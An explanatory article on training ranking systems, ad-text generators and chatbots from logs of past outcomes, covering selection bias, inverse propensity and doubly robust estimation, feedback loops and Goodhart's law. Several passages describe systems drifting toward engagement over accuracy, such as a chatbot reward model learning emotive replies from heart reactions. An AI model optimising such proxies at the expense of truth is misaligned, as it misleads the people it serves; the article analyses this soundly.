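# Tuning automated influence on logs of past outcomes: selection bias, feedback loops and drift toward engagement

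## How a system learns influence tactics from a log of past outcomes

Much of what people read online reaches them through software that learned from earlier audiences. Ranking software orders social media posts, language models write advertisements and answer questions, and campaign staff use testing tools to choose among versions of an appeal. Developers can tune all of these systems on an *outcome log*, which records the situation, the message or item shown, and the measured response for each past action. A newspaper's log might hold ten million lines, each listing a reader, a headline and whether the reader clicked.

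Tuning a system on past outcomes can produce tactics that nobody wrote down. If headlines phrased as questions drew more clicks last month, a model fitted to that month's log will score question headlines higher, and the site will show more of them, though no editor made a rule about questions. A system can learn to use urgency, flattery, indignation or clear explanation in the same way, if they drew the response. Which tactics it learns depends on what the log contains and which response the developers count as success.

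### One entry in the log

In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe a Microsoft service they built to choose content for websites. Each entry in its log records the situation, the action, the response, and the probability with which the system chose that action. In their example of a news site, the situation might be the reader's location and browsing history, the action is the article at the top of the page, and the response is whether the reader clicks.

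A reader who usually reads sport opens the site on a phone in the evening, and four articles compete for the top slot. The site chooses by a *policy*, the rule or model that determines what a system shows or says in a given situation. "Show sports stories to sports readers" is a policy, and so is a neural network with a billion parameters. This site's policy favours the sports story, but to keep learning about the alternatives, it shows the favourite only four times in five and otherwise picks one of the four articles at random. The sports story therefore appears with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. This time the site randomly picks a story about a rail strike, and the reader taps it. The site logs the situation (phone, evening, sports reader), the story shown, the click, and the 0.05 probability of showing that story.

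That last number is the *propensity*, the probability with which the logging policy chose this action in this situation. The *logging policy* is the earlier policy whose choices produced the log, here the sports-first rule with its random draws. An analyst can use the propensity later to correct for the sports story having had seventeen times as many chances as the rail story. Not every training set includes it. In *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025), each training row has three parts: features of the post, features of the LinkedIn member, and a yes-or-no label for whether the member interacted with the post.

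The entry doesn't show how the reader would have responded to the three articles they did not see. By contrast, when a program sorts photographs of cats and dogs, the correct label shows how every possible guess would have fared. The reader's response also arrives seconds to days after the choice, often by a separate route, so software has to join it to the right entry. Agarwal and colleagues warn that because clicks on "clickbait" come quickly, they can temporarily bias a system toward such articles, so their service holds every entry for the same length of time before training on it.

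### From log to policy and back

Training turns the log into a new policy. In a feed, this usually means predicting several kinds of *engagement*, which is measured audience behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares, viewing time or return visits. A reader who stays on a post for half a minute has engaged with it, even if she disliked it. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict whether a member will linger on a post, like it, comment on it or share it. LinkedIn orders the feed by a weighted sum of these predictions. Before training, the engineers discard about nine in ten of the post views that drew no click.

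People choose the weights, and their choices affect which posts rank highest. On the social network X, the ranker adds up predicted replies, reposts, likes and other reactions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Outsiders can rarely trace such choices in full. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the code that X released in 2025. That system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and models predict how the user will engage with each. The public code calls or names the components that decide the ranking but does not contain them.

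Developers of a system that writes its own text also need scores for messages that no one has yet seen. They get them from a *reward model*, which learns from past outcomes to predict how well a new message will score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Meta, the owner of Facebook, from the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to a chatbot's replies. The model estimates the probability that a reply in a given conversation will receive a heart, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring replies. Those replies often contained emotionally rich, empathetic language, a tactic learned from the log rather than from any instruction. Such predictions can also be wrong. In another Meta system, the model that predicts which advertisements will do well gave so many false positives that, according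 to *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), it should only guide what the generator writes, while live tests determine which advertisements are best.

Before launching a new policy, a company may try *off-policy evaluation*, which uses a log made by another policy to estimate how the new one would perform. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service whose home page displays one prominent recommendation. The service logs what its current recommender showed and what users then streamed, and uses that log to estimate how often they would stream the picks of another recommender that they have never encountered.

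Once launched, the new policy becomes the logging policy for the next round. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's choices shape the data it is next trained on. If the news site stops showing rail stories to sports readers, next month's log will contain no clicks by sports readers on rail stories.

The same structure recurs in quite different products:

- A feed ranker starts from a user's history, places a post, and trains on whether the user lingered, liked or replied.
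- An ad-text generator, such as the Meta model in Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues' *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), starts from an advertiser's draft, writes variants, and learns from past click rates.
- A chatbot starts from a conversation, writes a reply, and learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal that OpenAI added in a 2025 update of its GPT-4o model.
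- A campaign starts from a list of supporters, sends them several versions of an appeal, counts the donations, and models the next appeal on the version that raised most.

### Learning once, periodically or continuously

Systems differ in how often they repeat this cycle. The simplest ones learn once from a fixed log. Jiang and colleagues describe training their generator in a single offline round on old advertisements, with no new responses arriving during training. Such a model learns any errors in the log, but its own choices don't affect its training.

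Periodic retraining lets a system learn from outcomes logged after its initial training. LinkedIn trained its earlier feed ranker on three weeks of data, then updated it daily with new interactions, and it also updates the successor daily. Highly active members dominate a single day's data, but Hertel and colleagues report no evidence so far that this makes the ranking worse for people who visit less often.

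In continuous learning, the model updates while it serves users. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that trains on real-time data streams and discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time. A continuous stream alone isn't necessarily good evidence, because it may contain only what the current policy already tends to choose. The Microsoft service combines continuous learning with live trials, which are deliberate random choices like showing the rail story to a sports reader.

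Live trials can also provide data for slower forms of learning. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested titles for a million items over two weeks for an online shopping platform run by Alibaba. Each item had five machine-written titles and one human-written title, all equally likely to appear, so every propensity was one in six. They trained their title generator on clicks from tests of this kind.

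Working systems often mix these modes. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes learning during deployment, offline analysis between deployments, and repeated redeployment, and notes that offline training can use one batch of data while the live system is already collecting the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one production cycle of training on logs, a trial on a small share of live traffic, and then a wider launch. Such a trial can stop a policy that lowers the measured response, but a policy that raises it by undesirable means will probably look like an improvement.

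### Attention, approval, changed belief and accurate belief

People who say a message "works" often fail to distinguish four outcomes: attention, approval, a change in belief, and the accuracy of the new belief. Suppose a post claims that a town's tap water is unsafe. A resident who stops scrolling to read it has given it attention. If she taps the heart, she has given it approval. If she thought the water was safe before and now thinks it is unsafe, the post has changed her belief. Her new belief is accurate only if the water is unsafe.

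One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. People stare at posts they detest, and they approve of posts that match what they already thought, which don't change their beliefs. *Accuracy* is the degree to which the factual claims in a message are true and supported, but an accurate message can still leave a reader with a false belief. For example, a post that correctly reports a laboratory's lead measurement is accurate on that point, but it can mislead readers if it omits that the sample came from one disused pipe.

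Attention and approval are easy to log because they pass through the company's own software, which can time how long a post stays on the screen and record each tap on a heart. Approval is much rarer than attention, but large services still collect plenty of it. Only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a Love reaction, yet Han and colleagues assembled a training set with a hundred thousand Love reactions.

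A log does not automatically record changes of belief. To detect one, someone has to survey people before and after they see a message, or compare those who saw it with a randomly chosen group who did not, and many people ignore surveys. Measuring whether people's beliefs are accurate also requires a reliable judgment of whether the claim is true, made before the next training run. This is infeasible with daily retraining and millions of posts, except in narrow settings where the answers are known beforehand, such as a quiz at the end of a lesson.

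So developers optimise a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal that matters. Clicks are a proxy even when the goal is commercial. Jiang and colleagues say that the true goal is purchases, which are too sparse to train on comfortably. A proxy may carry some information about accuracy. When Meta's researchers read the replies that had earned hearts, they found some factual answers that users apparently took to be correct. Yet the reward model trained on those hearts appeared to be poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Approval can reflect accuracy only as far as users can judge it, and people often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer.

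### Three faults that can occur separately

A system that learns from such a log can go wrong in three ways. The log may be misleading about which tactics work, the system's own choices may distort later logs, and the measured target may leave out accuracy.

Logs are usually misleading because of *selection bias*, the error that arises when the logged cases are not a random sample of the actions and people of interest. If the site showed the rail-strike story only to commuters, its high click rate is weak evidence of how everyone else would respond. People also introduce selection bias when they choose what to rate. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that compared the ratings people volunteer with the ratings they give to randomly chosen items. When people chose for themselves, they mostly rated items they liked, along with those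 that were especially good or bad.

A system's choices can distort its later logs in several ways, which Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) classify in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. A choice can determine whose outcomes are recorded, as when a hiring program receives performance data only about the people it selected. It can drive people away, as when speakers with a foreign accent give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and its later data then come from native speakers. It can also cause a *preference shift*, a change in what people want or believe that the system brings about, as when a reader's view of a tax moves after weeks of recommended articles. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, viewing time depends on what a system recommended even if the viewer's interests stay the same. Pagan and colleagues also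 find that some feedback loops reduce bias.

The Alibaba trial comes close to showing the third fault alone. Showing titles with equal probability makes the comparison between them fair, apart from chance, and a single round of training creates no loop, but the click counts don't measure whether a title describes the product truthfully. A health agency would show the first fault alone if it revised a leaflet once, using scores on a test of medical facts that only the keenest patients took. The target is accuracy and there is no loop, but the log misrepresents most patients. The second fault can occur alone in a tutoring program that assigns lessons at random and counts correct answers. If its jokes lead pupils to expect more of them, plain lessons will do worse next year. Each year's log is accurate for that year's pupils, but the program has helped shape how they respond.

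With real people, the faults usually occur together, and a feedback loop may take months to show. Some researchers therefore use a *simulated audience*, made up of language models or mathematical users that stand in for people. For instance, a thousand copies of a language model, each given an invented age and political outlook, might rate the same headlines. Pagan and colleagues use a simulated news recommender to show that different loops act on different parts of the system and produce different biases. A simulation lets a researcher turn on one fault at a time, more cleanly than any live platform allows, but its audience responds only as the researcher's model makes it respond.

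## What a log of past outcomes cannot show

Developers use an outcome log to learn how people would respond to a new policy. Selection bias can make the log a poor guide, and collecting more of the same data does not correct the bias. If the old system almost never sent a certain message to older readers, those cases will make up as small a share of ten million entries as of ten thousand.

### How responses go missing

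One source of selection bias is the old system's targeting. Facebook uses an auction to choose which advertisement a person sees, and the winner depends partly on how likely that person is predicted to respond. The log therefore overrepresents people who were likely to respond anyway. As Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer explain in *Close Enough* (2022), people who visit Facebook often tend to be more active elsewhere on the web. They have more chances to see an advertisement and would buy more online even without it. Comparing them with people who never saw the advertisement makes it look more effective than it is.

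An item's position on the page also affects how many clicks it gets. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of recommender systems, cite eye-tracking studies in which people examined only the first few items of a vertical list. People also trust the system's ordering and may overrate whatever it puts first. A mediocre article in the top slot can therefore get more clicks than a good one in the tenth.

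Missing responses are hard to interpret because someone who did not click may have disliked the item or may never have noticed it, and the log records both the same way. People who leave do not appear in later logs. Suppose 300 of a newsletter's 1,000 readers click on a typical issue. The editors adopt a more alarming style, and 400 of the readers who never click unsubscribe. The click rate rises from 30% to 50%, although the number of clicks is still 300.

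Finally, the log contains nothing about actions the old system never tried. A film or music service with a large catalogue, for example, may recommend only a small percentage of it. Krauth, Wang and Jordan note in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) that retraining can make all this worse.

### Two messages and two audiences

A small invented example shows how badly a raw log can mislead. A system has two messages, A and B, and an audience of 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 indifferent people. It sends B to enthusiasts with probability 0.9 and A to indifferent people with probability 0.9, and otherwise sends the other message. The log then looks like this:

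| Group | Message | People | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | A | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Enthusiasts | B | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Indifferent | A | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| Indifferent | B | 100 | 5 | 5% |

Message A does better in both groups. But if an analyst combines the groups, A has 78 clicks from 1,000 people (7.8%) and B has 185 from 1,000 (18.5%). B looks more than twice as good because it went mostly to people who click more often on either message. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

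If everyone were sent B, 12.5% would click, since half the audience clicks on B at 20% and the other half at 5%. A manager who trusted the raw rates would expect 18.5% and send B to everyone. The old system did better than 12.5%, with 263 clicks from 2,000 people, or about 13.2%. Sending A to everyone would raise the rate to 15%.

### Inverse propensity weighting

In this example the analyst could compare the messages within each group. But real systems distinguish millions of situations, most of which occur only once, so analysts need a method that doesn't require sorting people into groups.

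Pollsters face a similar problem when some kinds of people rarely answer surveys. If only one young man in ten responds, the pollster can count each young man's response ten times. *Inverse propensity weighting* applies the same idea to logged choices by dividing each response by its propensity, the probability that the old system would make that choice. Enthusiasts had a 0.1 probability of receiving A, so their 24 clicks count as 240. Indifferent people had a 0.9 probability, so their 54 clicks count as 60. The total is 300 clicks from 2,000 people, which is the correct 15%. For B, the same arithmetic gives 200 plus 50 clicks, or 12.5%.

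The general formula estimates the value V of any new policy π from a log with n entries:

V(π) = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the situation in entry i, aᵢ is the message sent and rᵢ is the response, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The propensity is p(aᵢ | xᵢ), and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would send the same message in the same situation. Entries where the new policy would have sent a different message contribute zero. For a policy that sends A to enthusiasts and B to everyone else, the formula combines the 240 weighted clicks with the 50 and gives an estimated click rate of 14.5%, even though no system has ever used that policy.

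If the propensities are correct and never zero, this estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated logs. It can still be far off in any single log.

### Large weights and the cost of capping them

The estimate for A depends heavily on the 100 enthusiasts who received it, because each of their clicks counts ten times. If five more of them had clicked by chance, the estimate would have risen from 15% to 17.5%, a change as large as the difference between A and B. Chance alone would put B ahead of A in about one in six logs with these group sizes. This error would be very rare in a log ten times as large.

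In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), Dudík, Langford and Li show how small propensities increase an estimate's variance, which measures how much the estimate would scatter across repeated logs. One part of the variance grows in proportion to (1 − p)/p, where p is the propensity, or the probability that the old system chose the message. That factor is 1 when p is 1/2, 9 when p is 1/10, and 999 when p is 1/1000.

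A common response is *clipping*, which caps the weights. This makes the estimate steadier but reintroduces some of the bias that the weights removed. With a cap of 8, A's estimate falls to 12.6% and B's to 12%, so A still ranks first. With a cap of 5, A's falls to 9% and B's to 11.25%, so B wrongly ranks first again. An analyst with a real log does not know the right answer, so they cannot easily tell whether a cap is too tight.

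### Adding a prediction

Another approach is to train a model that predicts how each person would respond to each message, and then average its predictions for the new policy. This avoids large weights, but any systematic error in the model biases the estimate. Errors are especially likely where the new policy departs from the old one, since the model was trained on few examples there.

The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two methods. It starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct them:

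V(π) = (1/n) · Σ ( q(xᵢ, π) + (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ) )

q(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the predicted response to the message that the old system sent, and q(xᵢ, π) is the predicted response to what the new policy would send. Suppose the model predicts that 20% of enthusiasts would click on A, when 24% actually would, and correctly predicts 6% for indifferent people. Its predictions alone would put A's click rate at 13%. But the 100 enthusiasts who received A clicked 24 times rather than the predicted 20. Each of the four extra clicks counts ten times, which adds two percentage points and brings the estimate to 15%.

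The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. If both are somewhat wrong, the two errors multiply, so the estimate is often still close. Suppose the engineers also recorded the propensity for those enthusiasts as 0.2 instead of 0.1. Inverse propensity weighting alone would then put A at 9%, while the doubly robust estimate would be 14%.

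Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public datasets for which they knew the right answers. They turned each dataset into a log by revealing the result of only one randomly chosen guess per example, and repeated this 500 times. Estimates from predictions alone were badly biased. Both weighting methods were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. Even good predictions can't remove all of the variation, because whether a particular person clicks is partly chance. In the example of A and B, this chance accounts for most of the variation.

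### Messages that the old system never sent

Suppose the old system had never sent A to an enthusiast. The weighted log would contain only the 60 clicks from indifferent people, and the estimate for A would be 3% instead of 15%. The missing 12 points come from clicks that enthusiasts would have made, and even a log a thousand times as large would still omit them.

In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), Sachdeva, Su and Joachims prove that this holds in general. The bias equals the average response that the new policy would have received from actions the old one never took. Clipping can't help, because the log has no entries for those actions. The doubly robust formula also has no logged outcomes to correct the model with, so for those actions it returns the model's uncorrected prediction.

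The way developers score responses determines whether untried messages look bad or good. The weighted sum has no term for an untried message, which is equivalent to scoring it zero. Zero is the worst possible score if a click scores 1 and no click scores 0, but it is the best possible score if a complaint scores −1 and no complaint scores 0, so in that case an untried message looks perfect. In one of Sachdeva and colleagues' examples, scores run from −1 to 0 and one policy has a true average of −0.7. If the old system never made 60% of that policy's choices, a learner may choose it over a policy that averages −0.1, even with unlimited data.

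The researchers compare three ways of handling actions that the old system never tried. Developers can forbid those actions, but this rules out a promising message even when very similar ones did well with similar people. They can extrapolate from the actions that the old system did try, but the result then depends on how accurate the extrapolation is. Or they can consider only policies that rarely choose untried actions, which the researchers found particularly effective. None of these methods reveals how people would respond to an untried message. Developers can find that out only by sending it, for instance by deliberately choosing some messages at random.

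The problem is acute for systems that write their own text. A newly written advertisement is usually not in the log, and the chance that the old system would have produced exactly those words is zero or close to it. Developers therefore have to rely on a reward model, which extrapolates from the log.

### Why the best-looking tactic disappoints

When a developer picks the option with the highest estimate out of many, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose a campaign tests 20 headlines on 1,000 people each, and every headline has a true click rate of 5%. By chance, the highest observed rate will be about 6.3% on average. When the campaign adopts that headline, its click rate falls back to about 5%, though neither the headline nor the audience has changed. With 100 headlines, the highest observed rate would average about 6.7%.

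The tactic with the best results in a log may be better than the others, but it has usually also been lucky, so it will tend to do worse in future than it did in the log. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

Tactics that few people saw are especially likely to rank first. If only 50 people saw a headline with a true rate of 5%, there is about a one-in-four chance that its observed rate will be 8% or higher. In a log with dozens of such headlines, several will probably look better than a good headline that thousands of people saw. Propensity weighting makes this worse, because rare choices get the largest weights. A theorem in *Recommendations as Treatments*, by Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), limits how much worse the selected candidate can be than its estimate suggests.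 The limit loosens slowly as the number of candidates grows and quickly as propensities shrink.

The message that did best in a log may have won partly by luck. The usual remedy is to test it again on new people, because the same luck is unlikely to recur. This is harder when software does the selecting. Training a text generator to maximise a reward model's score in effect selects from a huge number of possible messages, and those with the highest scores will tend to be ones whose scores are too high.

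### Corrected ratings

Schnabel and colleagues first tested propensity weighting on a complete table of ratings by 944 users for 1,683 films. They filled in the table themselves, then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings much more likely to appear than low ones. Among the flawed predictors they compared, one predicted five stars for some films that users would give one star, and another predicted five stars for an equal number of four-star films. The first is worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, however, the first looked far better, at 0.011 against 0.173, because one-star ratings seldom appeared in the sample. Weighting recovered the correct errors for both.

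They then trained two models on real ratings that people had chosen to give, one with weights and one without, and tested both on ratings of randomly selected items. Weighting cut the average squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 for songs on Yahoo, and from 1.202 to 1.093 for coats in a simulated online shop.

The song result is impressive, but the researchers estimated its propensities using a small sample of the random ratings, which an ordinary log does not contain. For the coats, they estimated propensities only from facts about the shoppers and the coats, and the improvement was much smaller.

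### Facebook advertisements against randomised trials

Gordon and colleagues ran a much harder test, using 663 large advertising experiments on Facebook from late 2019 and early 2020. In each experiment, Facebook had randomly assigned some users to a control group that could not see the advertisement, so the researchers knew the advertisement's true effect. They then ignored the control group and tried to recover that effect by comparing users who happened to see the advertisement with users who did not.

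They adjusted for differences between these users with more than 5,000 pieces of information, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of how each user would respond. One method matched people with similar estimated propensities. The other, double machine learning, combined estimated propensities with predicted outcomes, much as the doubly robust estimator does. The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which an advertisement raised the rate of some action among people who saw it.

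| Action | Randomised trial | Propensity matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Both methods usually came closer to the truth than a raw comparison, but their typical errors were still larger than the effects they were estimating. For purchases and other final steps, the median gap between the double machine learning estimate and the trial result was 57 percentage points. The methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

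The researchers blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs a new auction for each advertising slot and does not keep all the information that determined the result, so nobody can reconstruct the propensities accurately. The researchers argue that missing support was not the main obstacle, because chance affects who sees an advertisement. For example, a user may go hiking without internet access, or an advertiser may run out of money for the day. The experiments came only from advertisers who chose to run large trials, so the size of the errors may differ elsewhere. Still, the researchers had better data than most advertisers have.

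Corrections can work when analysts know how the old system made its choices. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes how Nair and colleagues studied a casino that had targeted promotions according to customers' past gambling. Because the researchers knew the targeting rule, they could estimate without bias how customers responded. In a field experiment, a new targeting policy based partly on those estimates earned more profit than the alternatives. Cases where the training data lack propensities, such as LinkedIn's, are more like Facebook's than the casino's.

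### Advertising tests with unequal audiences

Experiments do not always solve the problem, because some tests that look random are only partly random. Facebook and Google offer advertisers *A/B tests*, which compare two or more advertisements. The platform randomly decides which advertisement each user is eligible to see, but its targeting software then picks which eligible users see it. If the software predicts that gardeners will like one advertisement and accountants the other, the two will reach different audiences. Braun and Schwartz (2024) call this *divergent delivery* in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

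Researchers tested 14 advertisements on Facebook, most of them recruiting for the City of Detroit, and reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw advertisements for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for patrol officers, though the researchers had requested the same audience for both. The difference is modest, but gender was one of the few characteristics the platform reported, and its software also uses many that advertisers can't see.

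Braun and Schwartz use invented numbers to show that this can reverse a result. Advertisement A has a lift of 12 among "Poets" and 31 among "Quants", while B has 8 and 29, so A is better with both groups. But Quants make up 42% of the people who see A and 74% of those who see B, so B appears better overall, with a lift of 24 against A's 20. This is the same reversal as in the two-group example, except that the advertiser doesn't know who is a Poet or a Quant and so cannot correct for it.

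Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common such imbalances are. Four of the five authors work for Meta at least part-time, which gave them data that outsiders lack. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the comparisons between audiences showed a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, only 0.16% did.

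They argue that divergent delivery is intentional and often useful, because an advertiser who will keep using Facebook's targeting wants to know how an advertisement performs with that targeting. Results of this kind are a reasonable basis for choosing next week's advertisement on the same platform, but they do not show which wording is more persuasive. A text generator trained on them could learn to imitate wording that succeeded because of who saw it.

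Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by asking the platform to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to buy, and by keeping budgets, placements and other settings identical. Burtch and colleagues found little or no imbalance in the past tests that met their strictest conditions, but there were only 20 of these. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), which reports a field experiment on comment sections, used similar settings for this reason.

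### Unbiased estimates of engagement

Suppose a developer avoids all these problems. The log contains the true propensities, the old system tried every message on every kind of person, there is enough data to keep the noise small, and the winner has passed a second test. The developer then has an unbiased estimate of r, the response in the log. If r is a click, that estimate contains no information about accuracy.

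The formulas would work just as well if r measured accuracy. A developer could quiz readers after each message and set r to the share of questions they answered correctly, and weighting would correct that share for targeting in the same way. But no adjustment to a log of clicks can show how many questions readers would have answered correctly. Even the randomised trials that Gordon and colleagues used as their benchmark measured only actions such as page views and purchases.

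Better statistics can make a system's messages less accurate. Suppose message A claims that a herbal tea cures colds, and message B correctly reports that a trial found no effect. A developer who relied on the raw log would send B to everyone. But after correcting the log for selection bias, the developer would find that A earns more clicks, 15% against 12.5%, and would send the false claim to all 2,000 people.

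## Why maximising engagement can cost accuracy: the theory

Even with unbiased data, maximising clicks can favour a false message over a true one. Suppose that message A is now an accurate note that most colds clear up without treatment, B is an accurate report that a trial of a herbal tea found no effect, and C is the false claim that the tea cures colds. If everyone received the same message, 15% would click on A, 12.5% on B and 16% on C. A correct estimator ranks C first, so a system that maximises clicks sends the false claim to all 2,000 people, for 320 clicks instead of the 300 that A would get.

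Collecting more data makes this outcome more likely. With 1,000 people per message, C would beat A, the accurate message, nearly three-quarters of the time, though A would sometimes come out ahead by chance. With 10,000 people per message, C would win about 97% of the time.

These numbers are invented so that C wins. If C had drawn 14%, the same system would have sent A. Whether a system drifts towards falsehood depends on how engagement correlates with accuracy across all the messages it can choose from.

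### Picking the best of many messages

Suppose we score a large pool of messages for engagement and accuracy, and express each score in standard deviations from the pool's average. Let r, which lies between −1 and 1, be the correlation between the two scores. If the scores are jointly normal, which implies that each follows a bell curve and that average accuracy changes linearly with engagement, then messages whose engagement is e standard deviations above average have an average accuracy of r × e.

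A system draws n messages at random from the pool and sends the one with the highest engagement. If m(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve, then:

expected accuracy of the chosen message = r · m(n)

| Candidates (n) | m(n) | Accuracy if r = −0.2 | Accuracy if r = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| 12 | 1.63 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
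| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.65 | +0.65 |

If the correlation between engagement and accuracy were −0.2, engagement would account for only 4% of the variation in accuracy, and someone reading through the pool might not notice any pattern. Yet choosing the most engaging of 100 messages would lower expected accuracy by half a standard deviation, to a level that about 69% of the pool exceeds. About three in ten messages chosen this way would still be more accurate than average.

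Under these assumptions, the sign of r determines whether selection raises or lowers accuracy, and n affects only the size of the change. With r = +0.2, the same system would improve accuracy by half a standard deviation, and with r = 0 it would make no difference on average. A text generator that can produce a thousand variants can therefore raise or lower accuracy by more than an editor who compares two headlines.

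The relevant correlation between accuracy and engagement is the one among the messages a particular system can choose, and it can differ between sources. In *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021), for example, less accurate stories tended to draw more engagement at misinformation sites, while the opposite was true at mainstream sites.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, which could all occur in a news feed:

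- Regressional: the proxy is only loosely related to the goal. With r = +0.2, the best of 100 messages is 2.5 standard deviations above average in engagement but only 0.5 in accuracy.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other. Careful articles may hold readers longer because they are long, but padding a careless article does not make it careful.
- Adversarial: other people learn what the system rewards and exploit it, as when publishers write headlines to suit a ranker.
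- Extremal: a relationship that holds among ordinary cases fails among extreme ones.

In the extremal mechanism, picking the most engaging item can yield an inaccurate one even when engagement and accuracy are positively correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among 99 honest headlines, and the hundredth headline is a hoax, four standard deviations above average in engagement and three below in accuracy. The correlation across all 100 is still about 0.34, but a system that picks the most engaging headline will almost always pick the hoax. The simple rule about the sign of r fails here because it assumes that the scores are jointly normal, and with the hoax included they no longer are.

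*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both follow bell curves, selecting more strongly on the measure keeps improving the goal. This can fail if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. In one of the paper's examples, the measure and the goal have a correlation above 0.9999, yet the most extreme selection does no better than choosing at random.

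El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommender whose designers underestimated how far recommendations would shift a user's tastes. The designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The version that looked best by that measure scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. They do not regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a high correlation across all versions does not guarantee that the top-ranked one is close to the best.

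The discrepancy may also depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that selection still improves the goal if the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more. But in another example, the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Fabricated news could plausibly work this way, since a writer who is free to invent facts can make a story more striking than any true one.

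### Rewarding only part of the job

The same problem arises when employers pay for performance. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

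In their starkest example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing if he neglects these entirely. For a fixed wage, the contractor will do a certain amount of work and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time makes him put all his effort into that. The best contract of the kind they study therefore pays no bonus, even if the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly.

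This result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's attention. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, a bonus for test scores would encourage both. Accuracy and engagement may compete in a short headline, where a qualification such as "in mice" takes room from a more exciting phrase. They may support each other in a video about fixing a tap, because viewers want instructions that work. The comparison with employees is limited, because a contractor on a fixed wage may have professional standards of his own, while training on clicks gives a model no standard of accuracy beyond what it learned earlier.

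Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse AI systems whose goals leave out things that people value. Their example is a content recommender scored on four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Its overall value is the sum of the four scores. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the squared scores cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

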